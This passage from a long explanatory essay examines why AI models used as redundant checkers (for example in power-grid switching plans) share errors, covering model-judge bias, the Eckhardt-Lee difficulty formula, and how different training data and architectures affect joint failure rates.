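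Similar mistakes cause a particular problem when one model grades another, a common practice among developers because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its answers as the answer key. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

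Goel and colleagues asked nine judge models whether written answers from various models were right, without giving them an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Because similar models may simply have been better, the team also controlled for true accuracy and still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model from Meta 67% correct, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

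If a grid operator had a strong model write the answer key for its test plans, any mistake the model shares with the checkers would count as a correct answer. The test would then miss the joint failures it was meant to find.

### Forecasts, estimates and metaphors

Most work that people give to AI is very different from answering multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and removing questions whose outcomes might have leaked into training made little difference. The paper cites a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 as usual for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research rather than from people who answered the same questions, so the comparison is rough. A surprising event also pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, which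 creates some correlation even between forecasters with nothing in common.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports similar values for 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or at 0.64 to 0.67 when the calculation limited the influence of extremely large and small quantities. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

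Some requests have no single right answer. A control room might ask each checker to list ways a plan could go wrong, and three identical lists would be worth little more than one, even if everything on them was true. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied such open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 from real chatbot conversations, had each model answer every request 50 times, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

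These values are far above those for answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to this comparison because two descriptions of a phone case will always resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. When they compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, between 20% and 32% of the pairs also exceeded 0.8.

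Real pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as that, so the effect remains under the stricter comparison. The river still appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. But neither team gave the same requests to people, so it's unclear how much of the similarity is specific to machines. If an operator asks several models the same open question, the models will probably put the same idea first.

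### Some cases are hard for every system

The objection about phone cases also applies to errors, because checkers with nothing else in common can all fail on the same confusing plan. Kim and colleagues faced this problem in a simulated job market where 20 employers each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have excluded 0.3% (0.75²⁰). However, some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

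Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for NASA, which was interested in having several teams write the same flight-control program and letting the programs vote. They began with a population of programs that might have been written for the job. The difficulty of a case x, written θ(x), is the share of that population that fails on it. The joint failure rate then follows in three steps:

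1. Draw two programs at random, separately. On case x each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaged over all the cases that arise in use, the chance that both fail is the mean of θ².
3. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Therefore

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

An engineer who assumes independence would calculate the squared mean, which underestimates the chance of joint failure by the variance of difficulty. This estimate is correct only if every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin gives tails half the time, but both give tails on 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of tosses instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the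 other.

In the grid example, suppose that each checker has a 40% chance of failing on a tenth of the plans and never fails on the rest. The mean failure rate is still 4%, but two checkers both fail on 0.1 × 0.4² = 1.6% of plans, ten times the 0.16% expected if their failures were independent. The same formula covers the outdated manual, where the probability of failure is 100% on one plan in a hundred and about 3% on the rest.

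| How difficulty varies (mean always 4%) | Both of two wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan 4% | 0.16% | 0.47% |
| One plan in 100 at 100%, the rest at 3% | 1.09% | 1.27% |
| One plan in 10 at 40%, the rest at 0% | 1.60% | 3.52% |

With the last pattern, two extra checkers lower the error rate only from 4% to 3.5%. This is because the plans that cause trouble are hard enough that the second and third checkers often get them wrong too, not because the checkers share a manual or supplier.

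Eckhardt and Lee also show that the problem affects even very reliable programs. In one of their examples, the average program fails on 2 cases in 10,000, and no case causes more than a tenth of the population of programs to fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if their errors were independent, but it takes seventeen with this spread of difficulty. When more than half of the population fails on a case, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% fail, a majority vote is wrong 65% of the time with three programs and 68% with five.

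The formula gives an average over pairs drawn at random. A particular pair may do better, and Eckhardt and Lee mention pairs that never fail together. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes later theory showing that teams required to use different methods can in principle produce programs that do better than independent ones. This requires that cases hard for one method be easy for another. In practice, programs written by AI still tend to fail together, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports groups of programs that failed on the same inputs across different agents and programming languages.

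### Difficulty or sameness

The baselines that Kim and Goel and their colleagues use allow for the accuracy of models but treat all questions as equally hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed answers from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that includes difficulty. They borrowed it from educational testing, where examiners have to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question:

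P(model j is right on question i) = Φ(aᵢsⱼ + dᵢ).

Here sⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ reflects how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these values from the records, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated the differences. Any correlation is agreement that neither ability nor difficulty explains.

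Without the difficulty term, the 72 models on HELM looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier papers. When Jo and colleagues added the term, most of the correlation disappeared, and some pairs became slightly negatively correlated. On the Hugging Face data, the correlation shrank but did not disappear.

This could be consistent with Goel and colleagues' earlier report that difficulty was not an important confounder, because they were studying why similarity rises with accuracy, not how much correlation there is to begin with, as Jo and colleagues were. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Difficulty could therefore account for much of the correlation without explaining why similarity rises with accuracy.

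The second experiment makes the first much less reassuring. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which average many decision trees, and the rest used two other methods. When the team analysed the random forests alone, they seemed to have almost no excess correlation, although they were built alike. As the team added other kinds of models to the analysis, the correlation among the same forests emerged. OpenAI's models on HELM also looked independent until the analysis included models from other companies.

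This happens because nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so the analyst infers its difficulty from how many models get it wrong. In a population of near-copies, a shared blind spot makes a question look extremely hard, and the baseline then treats their shared failure as expected. If all of the grid operator's candidate checkers had learned from the outdated manual, plans with that type of switch would just look difficult. A single checker trained on the corrected manual would get them right and expose the shared mistake.

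Statistics alone can't settle which baseline to use. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint failures, there is a baseline under which the models are independent. One can always invent a hidden property of each question that determines exactly which models fail on it, and a baseline that accounts for this property leaves no correlation to explain. The analyst therefore has to decide, from knowledge of the subject, which causes of agreement the baseline should account for.

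Using other models as the baseline has the same weakness. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* judges each pair among 38 models against how often the other 36 give the same wrong answer to a question. This accounts for tempting wrong options, but it also builds any mistake common to all 38 models into the baseline.

When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the Hugging Face models fell into two clusters. The clusters lined up with the models' developers and families, and had little to do with accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Models with common ancestry can inherit the same flaws, so at least some of the similarity among them is real. The HELM models showed no such structure. They may fail independently once ability and question difficulty are accounted for, or they may be too similar for the data to reveal any structure.

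### Why the user is harmed either way

Suppose two checkers pass a plan that puts current into a line while a crew is working on it. The crew is in the same danger whether the plan was confusing or both checkers had learned from a bad manual. The rate at which both checkers fail on real plans determines the risk, and it can be counted without a theory of difficulty. An operator can't judge how safe it is from a finding of "no excess correlation" after a correction for difficulty. In the example with 40% difficulty on a tenth of the plans, a perfect correction would give a correlation of zero even though the checkers failed together ten times as often as independence predicts.

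The operator's next step depends on the cause. If the checkers share a defect, a system without that defect will help. If a plan is confusing because the maintenance records are incomplete, every system that reads those records will have difficulty with it, and the operator should improve the records or send someone to look at the line. Even then, the difficulty depends on which systems check the plan, and one that every language model gets wrong may be easy to check with a sensor on the switch.

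### A checklist for testing a set

1. Collect cases from the job itself, including rare ones. If the test contains more hard cases than real work does, weight the results by how often each kind occurs, or the joint failure rate will come out too high.
2. Get the answers from inspections, calculations or people, and keep AI models away from the key. Then recheck every case that all the systems "failed", because a wrong key looks exactly like a joint failure. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong, though these were not the main source of the shared errors.
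3. Keep the cases out of the suppliers' hands, so that no system can learn the answers in training.
4. Use the same instructions for every run and record each answer separately. In the same study, some models' answers from a single run had related errors, because the prompt differed between runs and all the answers in a run shared the effect of its version.
5. Count unsafe plans that the systems passed separately from safe plans that they blocked. Two checkers that both raise a false alarm waste an afternoon, while two that both miss a danger can kill someone.
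6. Test enough cases. Eleven joint failures in 1,000 plans put the true rate somewhere between about 0.5% and 2%. With 100 plans the operator would expect to see about one, which could easily be chance.
7. Report the joint failure rate first, next to each system's own error rate and the figure for independent errors. Give the correlation as well, but don't choose systems by it.
8. Measure sets of three or more directly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models in a set were wrong together far more often than their average pairwise correlation implied.
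9. To find the cause, repeat the analysis with a baseline that includes difficulty, and fit it to as varied a population as possible. Include older models, systems that aren't language models and, where they exist, human experts. If the result changes a lot with the baseline, read the failed cases one by one.
10. Where no answer key exists, put a claim and its opposite to each system separately, such as "the crew is clear of this line" and "the crew is not clear of this line". Two systems that accept both statements certainly share a mistake. The count is only a minimum, because systems that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one look as if they were right. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers.
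11. Run the whole test again whenever a supplier updates a model, since an update to one system can change which mistakes it shares with the others.

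## Training on different data

When two checkers keep missing the same faults, the obvious remedy is to train one of them on something else. If the operator knew that an outdated manual was to blame, a corrected manual would do. Usually nobody knows which documents are at fault, so developers change the data in bulk. They have four ways of doing this, from weak to strong:

1. Resample one dataset. Each model gets its own random draw from the same documents, in which some appear twice or more and others not at all. Statisticians call this bagging.
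2. Split one dataset. Each model gets its own share, and no document goes to two models.
3. Collect from different sources, languages or periods. Some documents may still end up in more than one set.
4. Collect separately and then remove every document that the sets have in common.

Splitting one collection in half also leaves two models with no documents in common. But both halves contain the same kinds of text and the same popular mistakes, so splitting diversifies the models much less than collecting data separately for each.

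### Resampling and splitting one dataset

Bagging gives each model as many documents as the original set contains, but some are repeats, so each model sees only about 63% of the different documents. This loss of data hurts neural networks. In *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), groups of image classifiers gained less from bagging than from training every member on all the data with different random starting values. A further run used 31,500 different images, about 63% of the full set, with no repeats. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the missing images caused most of the drop. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) also found that bagging made results worse, and *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) found the same in every experiment.

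Splitting a dataset removes the overlap between training sets. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers with the same design on separate random parts of a dataset and counted how often the two gave different answers to new cases. If each is wrong on 10% of cases, they can disagree on anything from 0% (exactly the same mistakes) to 20% (no mistakes in common). Pairs of image classifiers, decision trees and other methods all disagreed about as often as a single classifier was wrong, which would be about 10% in this example.

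That is enough to work out how many mistakes they shared. On a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, two checkers disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement = 2 × (error rate − joint failure rate).

If two classifiers disagree as often as each one is wrong, both are wrong together half that often. With more than two possible answers, the rate is higher, because some disagreements are between two wrong answers. If the operator's checkers behaved like these classifiers, training them on separate halves of the data would leave both wrong on 2% of plans, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent.

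Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, repeated the measurement and added pairs of networks that saw the same data in a different order or began from different starting values. Training on separate halves of the data made the networks' mistakes only slightly more different than training on the same data did. Pairs with separate data typically disagreed at 1.0 to 1.1 times the error rate of a single network, and pairs with the same data at roughly 0.8 to 1.0 times. If the networks were choosing between two answers, each would share about 45% to 50% of its mistakes with the other when trained on separate data, and 50% to 60% when trained on the same data.

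These were small image classifiers, so large language models trained on separate halves of the web might share more or fewer mistakes. A supplier also can't substitute a disagreement rate for a test with known answers. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that the link between disagreement and error can weaken as models disagree more.

### What independent samples can do

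Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold work out the theory in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Suppose a learner trained on a random sample of n examples has probability q of getting a particular switching plan wrong. If t learners each train on their own independent sample of that size, the probability that they all get that plan wrong is qᵗ. With q at 20%, the probability for three learners is 0.2³ = 0.8%, but they need three times as much data as one learner.

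Since q is specific to each plan, the joint failure rate over all plans is the average of qᵗ. Hard plans contribute most of that average, as in Eckhardt and Lee's calculation, which is why classifiers trained on separate data can still share half their mistakes. But if the average error rate is 4%, at most 8% of plans can have a q of 50% or more. On all the others, each extra learner trained on its own sample more than halves the chance that every learner fails.

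A learner can fail on a plan because the sample was misleading or because the random choices in training, such as the starting values, turned out badly. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold represent the results for one plan as a grid, with a column for each possible sample and a row for each set of random choices. If failures depend only on the sample, they fill whole columns, and if they depend only on the random choices, they fill whole rows. The table shows, for each of these extremes, the chance that all models fail on a plan that a single model gets wrong 25% of the time.

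| Cause of the failure | One model | Three runs on one sample | Three runs on separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of samples mislead every run | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |
| A quarter of random choices go wrong on any sample | 25% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

A developer can tell which row applies by retraining a checker on the same data with new random choices. If the retrained checker catches faults that the original missed, reruns can add diversity without other data. If every run misses the same faults, the developer needs other data. The results for image classifiers suggest that random choices caused many of their mistakes, since reruns on the same data disagreed nearly as often as networks trained on separate data.

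Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold also prove a guarantee for reruns. Suppose that q is below 50% and that, with the random choices held fixed, training on two different samples gives the same verdict on the plan with probability at least 1 − ρ. Then for at least 1 − √ρ of samples, the chance that k reruns all fail is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, the chance that three reruns all fail is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of samples. Training on three separate samples would lower that chance to 0.0125%. Making a learner this stable also multiplies the data it needs by a factor that grows at least roughly with 1/ρ². A developer with enough data for k separate samples usually does better to split it.

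Companies that adapt an existing base model generally can't repair its blind spots by fine-tuning each checker on different data. Suppose that half of all base models a developer might start from lead to a q of 40% on some plan, and the other half lead to a q of zero. The average is 20%, so three checkers with separately trained bases all fail 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If the three share one base, they all fail 0.5 × 0.4³ = 3.2% of the time, even if each is fine-tuned on its own data.

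### When the data contain no example

Some failures occur because the training data lacks relevant examples. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 involves a certain type of switch, and that a model can judge such plans only if it saw at least one in training. A random sample of n plans contains no plans with this switch with probability (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

| Plans in the sample | Chance that none has the rare switch |
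|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% |
| 7,000 | 0.09% |

Every model trained on a sample without the switch lacks the same knowledge, so training ten models instead of one doesn't help. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold prove that, in the worst case, pushing the probability that all the models fail on a case below γ requires multiplying the data by a factor that grows with log(1/γ). In this example, each tenfold cut in the risk takes about 2,300 more plans. A model that objected to everything unfamiliar would still catch the rare switch, but it would be wrong too often on other plans to count as accurate. The paper's own example is a small group of qualified applicants whom every model rejects because nobody from the group appeared in the shared data.

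Splitting the data doesn't overcome this limit. If seven models divide the 7,000 plans, each has a 36.8% chance of getting no example of the switch. The chance that all seven lack one is 0.368⁷ = 0.09%, the same as for one model trained on all the plans. A majority vote is less reliable, because at least four of the seven will lack an example about 23% of the time. So splitting makes sense here only if a single objection can stop a plan. If the utility never recorded a plan with that switch, no amount of its data will help.

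Splitting the data has an advantage when missing knowledge isn't the problem. For learning tasks where a perfect rule exists and the learner can express it, two models trained on separate halves have a better worst-case guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on all the data and used twice. This guarantee doesn't cover data with wrong labels, which an outdated manual produces.

### Splitting over several generations

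All this assumes that people wrote the training data. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, and a model that learns from its own output tends to get worse with each round of training. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, tests whether splitting the data slows this decline.

Hodel and West began with identical copies of a small language model and split a set of Wikipedia text into 1, 2, 4 or 16 equal, non-overlapping parts, one for each copy. After training, each model wrote continuations of its passages. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the models and trained the models again, repeating this process for ten rounds. After each round, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages that the models had not trained on. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text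 better.

A single model trained on all the text did best at first but got much worse over time, while sixteen models started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best in both of the model families tested. With models almost three times as large, the best number of models rose from four to sixteen, the most tested. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with original text each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models.

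The best number of models depended on their size and on how many rounds the experiment ran, so the result doesn't imply that a buyer should run four checkers. Each model in a larger set also trains on less text, which protects it once the text has become poor. Hodel and West think that both this and the exchange of text new to the receiving model contributed to the result. They averaged the models' perplexities and did not count the passages on which every model did badly, so the experiment doesn't measure joint failure.

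### Why separate documents carry the same mistakes

Randomly splitting the training data in half protects against an error that appears in very few documents, but not against a widespread one. If the outdated manual's rule survives in a single document, only one half will contain it. If five documents repeat the rule, the chance that one half doesn't contain it is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. If a thousand training slides, exam papers and forum answers repeat it, each half will contain about 500 of them.

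Models can learn a common mistake from their training data. When Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled a fixed share of the photographs in one class as another class, the trained network made the same mistake on new photographs at about the same rate.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest demonstration with generative models. The team trained pairs of networks to turn random noise into pictures of faces, removing duplicate photographs and then giving each network in a pair different ones. With up to 100 photographs each, the networks reproduced their own training pictures. With 100,000 each, they turned the same noise into nearly identical faces that did not resemble any in either training set. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) repeated the experiment and found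 that the two networks still differed when there was little noise to remove, so they agreed on the general structure but not on the fine detail. According to *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), later work traces much of the agreement to simple statistics that the two training sets share.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models, including language models that learned from Shakespeare or children's stories, and varied how much training data each pair shared. Pairs that shared more data developed more similar internal representations. Training for the same task had a similar effect. However, the experiment compared internal representations, and two models can have similar representations without failing on the same cases.

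For large commercial models, the effect of the data is hard to isolate. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four rival developers with questions about 300 writing systems, and all four misjudged the same features in the same direction. The paper attributes this to the web text the models share, but they probably also had similar fine-tuning. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) says that completely independent training data is unattainable at the scale of today's large models. It adds that two models may resemble each other because they were trained on the same text or because different texts describe the same world. The second kind of resemblance need not concern an operator if the texts are accurate.

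### Corpora from other sources

A few developers have trained language models on unusual text, mostly for reasons unrelated to backup. To avoid copyright disputes, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, described in *The Common Pile v0.1*, and trained two models called Comma on it. These perform about as well as models of the same size from Meta's first two Llama generations, which were trained with similar computing power. But the 30 sources include Wikipedia, program code from GitHub and pages from 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, which ordinary models also learn from. Comma's training data therefore overlaps with theirs, although the mixture is different and includes many patents, court decisions and government documents.

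Models trained only on text from an earlier period come closer to real separation. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, point out that modern models are all related because they learned from the web, either directly or through distillation. They trained talkie on English text published before 1931, and a twin with the same architecture and amount of compute on modern web pages. The twin scored higher on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did similarly well on language understanding and arithmetic.

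*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of school science questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, answered 77%. Part of that gap comes from questions about things unknown in 1913, but no grid operator would accept either period model as a checker.

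Modern knowledge still got into talkie. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. Later text can get in through introductions and footnotes added to old books, or through archives that record the wrong date. The developers then used one Claude model to grade talkie's answers during fine-tuning and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version talked in numbered lists, like a modern chatbot. To guard against such influence, Luo and colleagues built their model's practice answers only from words in the historical source and a short list of function words, but Claude still wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples.

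Language can separate corpora too. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), a model learned from English text written in two non-overlapping sets of symbols, as if they were two languages. Facts it learned in one did not carry over to the other, even at 7 billion parameters. A mistake found only in English text may therefore never reach a model trained only on Polish, unless someone translates the text containing it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. That paper also mentions a model meant to know only Chinese texts from before 1424. Its author later found eighteenth-century editorial additions in 19% of the documents.

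Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the errors of any of these models overlap with those of ordinary models. Levine and colleagues compared how many questions talkie and its twin got right, but not which ones both got wrong. Other researchers could check this, because talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection on Hugging Face offers both models for download. The closest evidence is the modest drop in error correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found when they paired models from different families. Those families differ in architecture and fine-tuning as well as data, so the drop can't be attributed to data alone.

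### What a buyer can ask for

A supplier who promises different data should be able to show where the data came from. The record should cover the fine-tuning as well as the main corpus, and give the source, date and language of each document. It should also name any base model and any AI system that wrote or graded training examples. For example, a list of only the books used to train Talkie would wrongly suggest that its training was entirely historical.

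Licence labels can be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues warn of "license laundering", in which someone other than the copyright holder republishes a work under a false licence. They left out several large collections because they didn't trust the labels. They also note that an open licence on a collection often doesn't cover the documents in it. A buyer should ask who attached each label and whether anyone checked a sample against the originals.

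The next step is to search the corpora for identical documents and long shared passages. The suppliers can do this themselves, or use an outside auditor if they won't show each other their data. A low count shows only that the wording differs, and the corpora may still contain the same errors. To find shared errors, the operator should list some false or outdated claims from its field, such as the old manual's rule, and have the auditor count the documents in each corpus that repeat them.

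Two corpora that share no documents may still both contain text written by the same AI model. Kandpal and colleagues avoided datasets of AI-written text for licensing reasons, but they collected web pages as late as 2024, when plenty of AI writing was already online. Software for detecting AI-written text misses some of it and flags some human writing. A reliable date before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is better evidence that a person wrote a document, and the buyer can ask what share of the corpus has such a date.

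Some suppliers won't let anyone inspect their training data. The operator can then question the model instead, as Luo and colleagues did when they tested models on events after their cutoff dates. The operator could give the new checker the start of an unusual rule that appears only in the outdated manual and ask it to finish the rule. If it answers correctly, the manual, or something copied from it, was probably in the training data. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the manual was absent, because a model can learn a bad rule without being able to recite it.

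## Using different architectures and training methods

A supplier that can't collect separate data can still build its second checker differently. The smallest change is to repeat the training from new random starting values. For a larger change, the supplier can alter the training settings, the architecture or the way the model learns from its examples.

### Another random start

A network's parameters begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the network's answers are. Many different sets of parameters have about equally low loss, and the starting numbers affect which one training reaches. Two trained networks can therefore have the same accuracy but apply different rules to cases that the training data didn't settle.

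In 2017 Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simple way to use this, the deep ensemble. A developer trains several networks with the same design on the same data, starting each from different random weights, and averages their predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether the valleys explain why this works. They saved copies of small image classifiers during training and found that copies from the same run gave much the same answers, while networks from different starts disagreed far more.

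Fort and colleagues also tried four methods that use less computation by generating variants of one trained network. At a given accuracy, the variants disagreed less than separately trained networks did, and the gap widened with harder tasks and more powerful networks. So a supplier that saves three versions from one training run provides less backup than one that trains three times. But even with separate runs, the image classifiers described earlier shared about half their mistakes.

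Training and storing five networks costs five times as much as training and storing one. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), five is a common number because each additional network adds less benefit. A utility could afford five small models that inspect photographs of power lines, but not five large language models.

### Other settings, designs and ways of learning

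Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the size of each step or the penalty on large parameters. A heavier penalty favours simpler rules, so it can change which solution a training run reaches. Changing the architecture changes which rules are easy to learn, and changing the training task changes what the network has to learn. A classifier trained on labels needs to learn only the features that the labels depend on, whereas a network trained to match photographs with captions has to learn to recognise whatever people write about.

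In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared ways of making models differ, using 82 models tested on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. They paired ResNet-50, a common network, with each of the other models and counted the photographs that only one model in the pair got right. Most comparisons used models with 74% to 78% accuracy, and when accuracy is this similar, a higher count means fewer joint failures. The count was lowest for models that differed only in their random starting point, and rose in turn for those that differed in hyperparameters, architecture, way of learning and training dataset.

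The study shows the counts only in charts, but a related measurement gives a sense of the steps. The team pooled the internal features of ResNet-50 and a second model, ranked them from least to most redundant, and counted how many a simple classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. A lower number suggests that the two models had learned more complementary features, though better features in the second model would also lower it.

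| How the second model differed | Features needed |
|---|---|
| Random start only | 2,304 |
| Hyperparameters | 2,057 |
| Architecture | 1,392 |
| Dataset, often with another way of learning | 512 |

Of the models paired with ResNet-50, the most different was ALIGN, which had learned to match web images with text. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of photographs and ALIGN on 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%, which is over a quarter fewer errors than ResNet-50 made alone. Since ALIGN differed in both data and training method, the improvement can't be credited to either alone. Only two of the 82 models differed in training method while keeping the same dataset, so there is little evidence on the effect of changing only the method.

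Models with different architectures had different strengths, but these didn't correspond to recognisable subjects. Models trained on different data had clearer specialities. CLIP, which learned from captions, did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. An operator can make use of a difference like that, for example by giving one checker more weight on certain kinds of plan.

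A weaker model can also improve a stronger one's accuracy if the two differ enough. Adding a version of CLIP with only 63.3% accuracy to ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. In another test, adding several models that were all below 78% to a model with 82.9% accuracy raised accuracy to 86.7%.

### Language models that read or write differently

Kim and colleagues found that language models with the same base architecture share more wrong answers, but such models often also share training data. Researchers have to hold the data fixed to isolate the effect of architecture.

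A transformer uses attention, which lets it look back at any earlier word. A state-space model, such as Mamba, reads in order and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. Hybrid models combine attention with layers that keep such a summary. In theory, these designs have different weaknesses. For example, working out which lines are live after step 15 of a switching plan requires following all the earlier steps in order. Li and Merrill (2026) explain in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* that, under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow every such sequence of updates, however long, while some recurrent designs can. But a summary of fixed size can't hold every word of a very long maintenance record.

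Li and Merrill looked for these weaknesses in Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two seven-billion-parameter models with closely matched data and training. They measured the probability that each model gave to the actual next word of a text. The hybrid's probability was about 3.9% higher on nouns, verbs and other content words, and 2.4% higher on function words such as "the". Its advantage almost vanished where the text repeated an earlier passage. In constructed tests, the hybrid was better at tracking who had which role, while Olmo 3, a transformer, was better at closing brackets.

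The pattern fits the theory, but a probability 4% higher will seldom change an answer, and Li and Merrill didn't count how many questions both models got wrong. The hybrid design doesn't seem to reduce capability. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that the hybrid matched Olmo 3 on a standard test of general knowledge after training on 49% less text.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) counted the errors shared by Mamba models and similar-sized Pythia transformers trained on the same text. They asked the largest pair, with 2.8 billion parameters each, 200 obscure factual questions. Each model answered three correctly, and both gave false answers to 182 of the questions. Independent errors would have overlapped about as much, because Pythia gave 187 false answers and Mamba 195, and 187 × 195 ÷ 200 ≈ 182. The test was too hard to show whether architecture affects which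 questions a model gets wrong.

A second test did separate the two. Sadi and colleagues put a false statement into a text, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then asked about it. The counts for the largest pair were:

| | Mamba repeated the falsehood | Mamba did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia repeated the falsehood | 560 | 90 |
| Pythia did not | 6 | 10 |

Mamba exposed 14% of the falsehoods that Pythia repeated. The gap was much wider between the versions with 1.4 billion parameters. In the longer texts, Pythia repeated 96% of the falsehoods and Mamba repeated 29%. The gap persisted on facts that both models had learned.

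Mamba is not necessarily the safer checker, because the models were instructed to answer only from the text and Pythia did so. A checker that relies on its own memory may catch an error in a maintenance record, but it will make a mistake if the record is right and its memory is out of date. An operator might want one checker that relies on memory and one that relies on the text, but should test both with false records and surprising true ones.

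Architecture seems to have little effect on how language models predict ordinary text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a recurrent model, RWKV, on identical text in the same order, with six random starts for each. After the first 80 of 4,000 training steps, the log-probabilities that any two of the models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. This suggests that the shared text determined most of what the models learned, but they were small, and a high correlation over all words can hide disagreement on the few that decide an answer.

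An ordinary language model writes one word after another, while a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation*, gave programming problems to three models of each kind. For 367 of the problems, at least one model of each kind found a solution. Only ordinary models solved another 149, and only diffusion models solved another 105.

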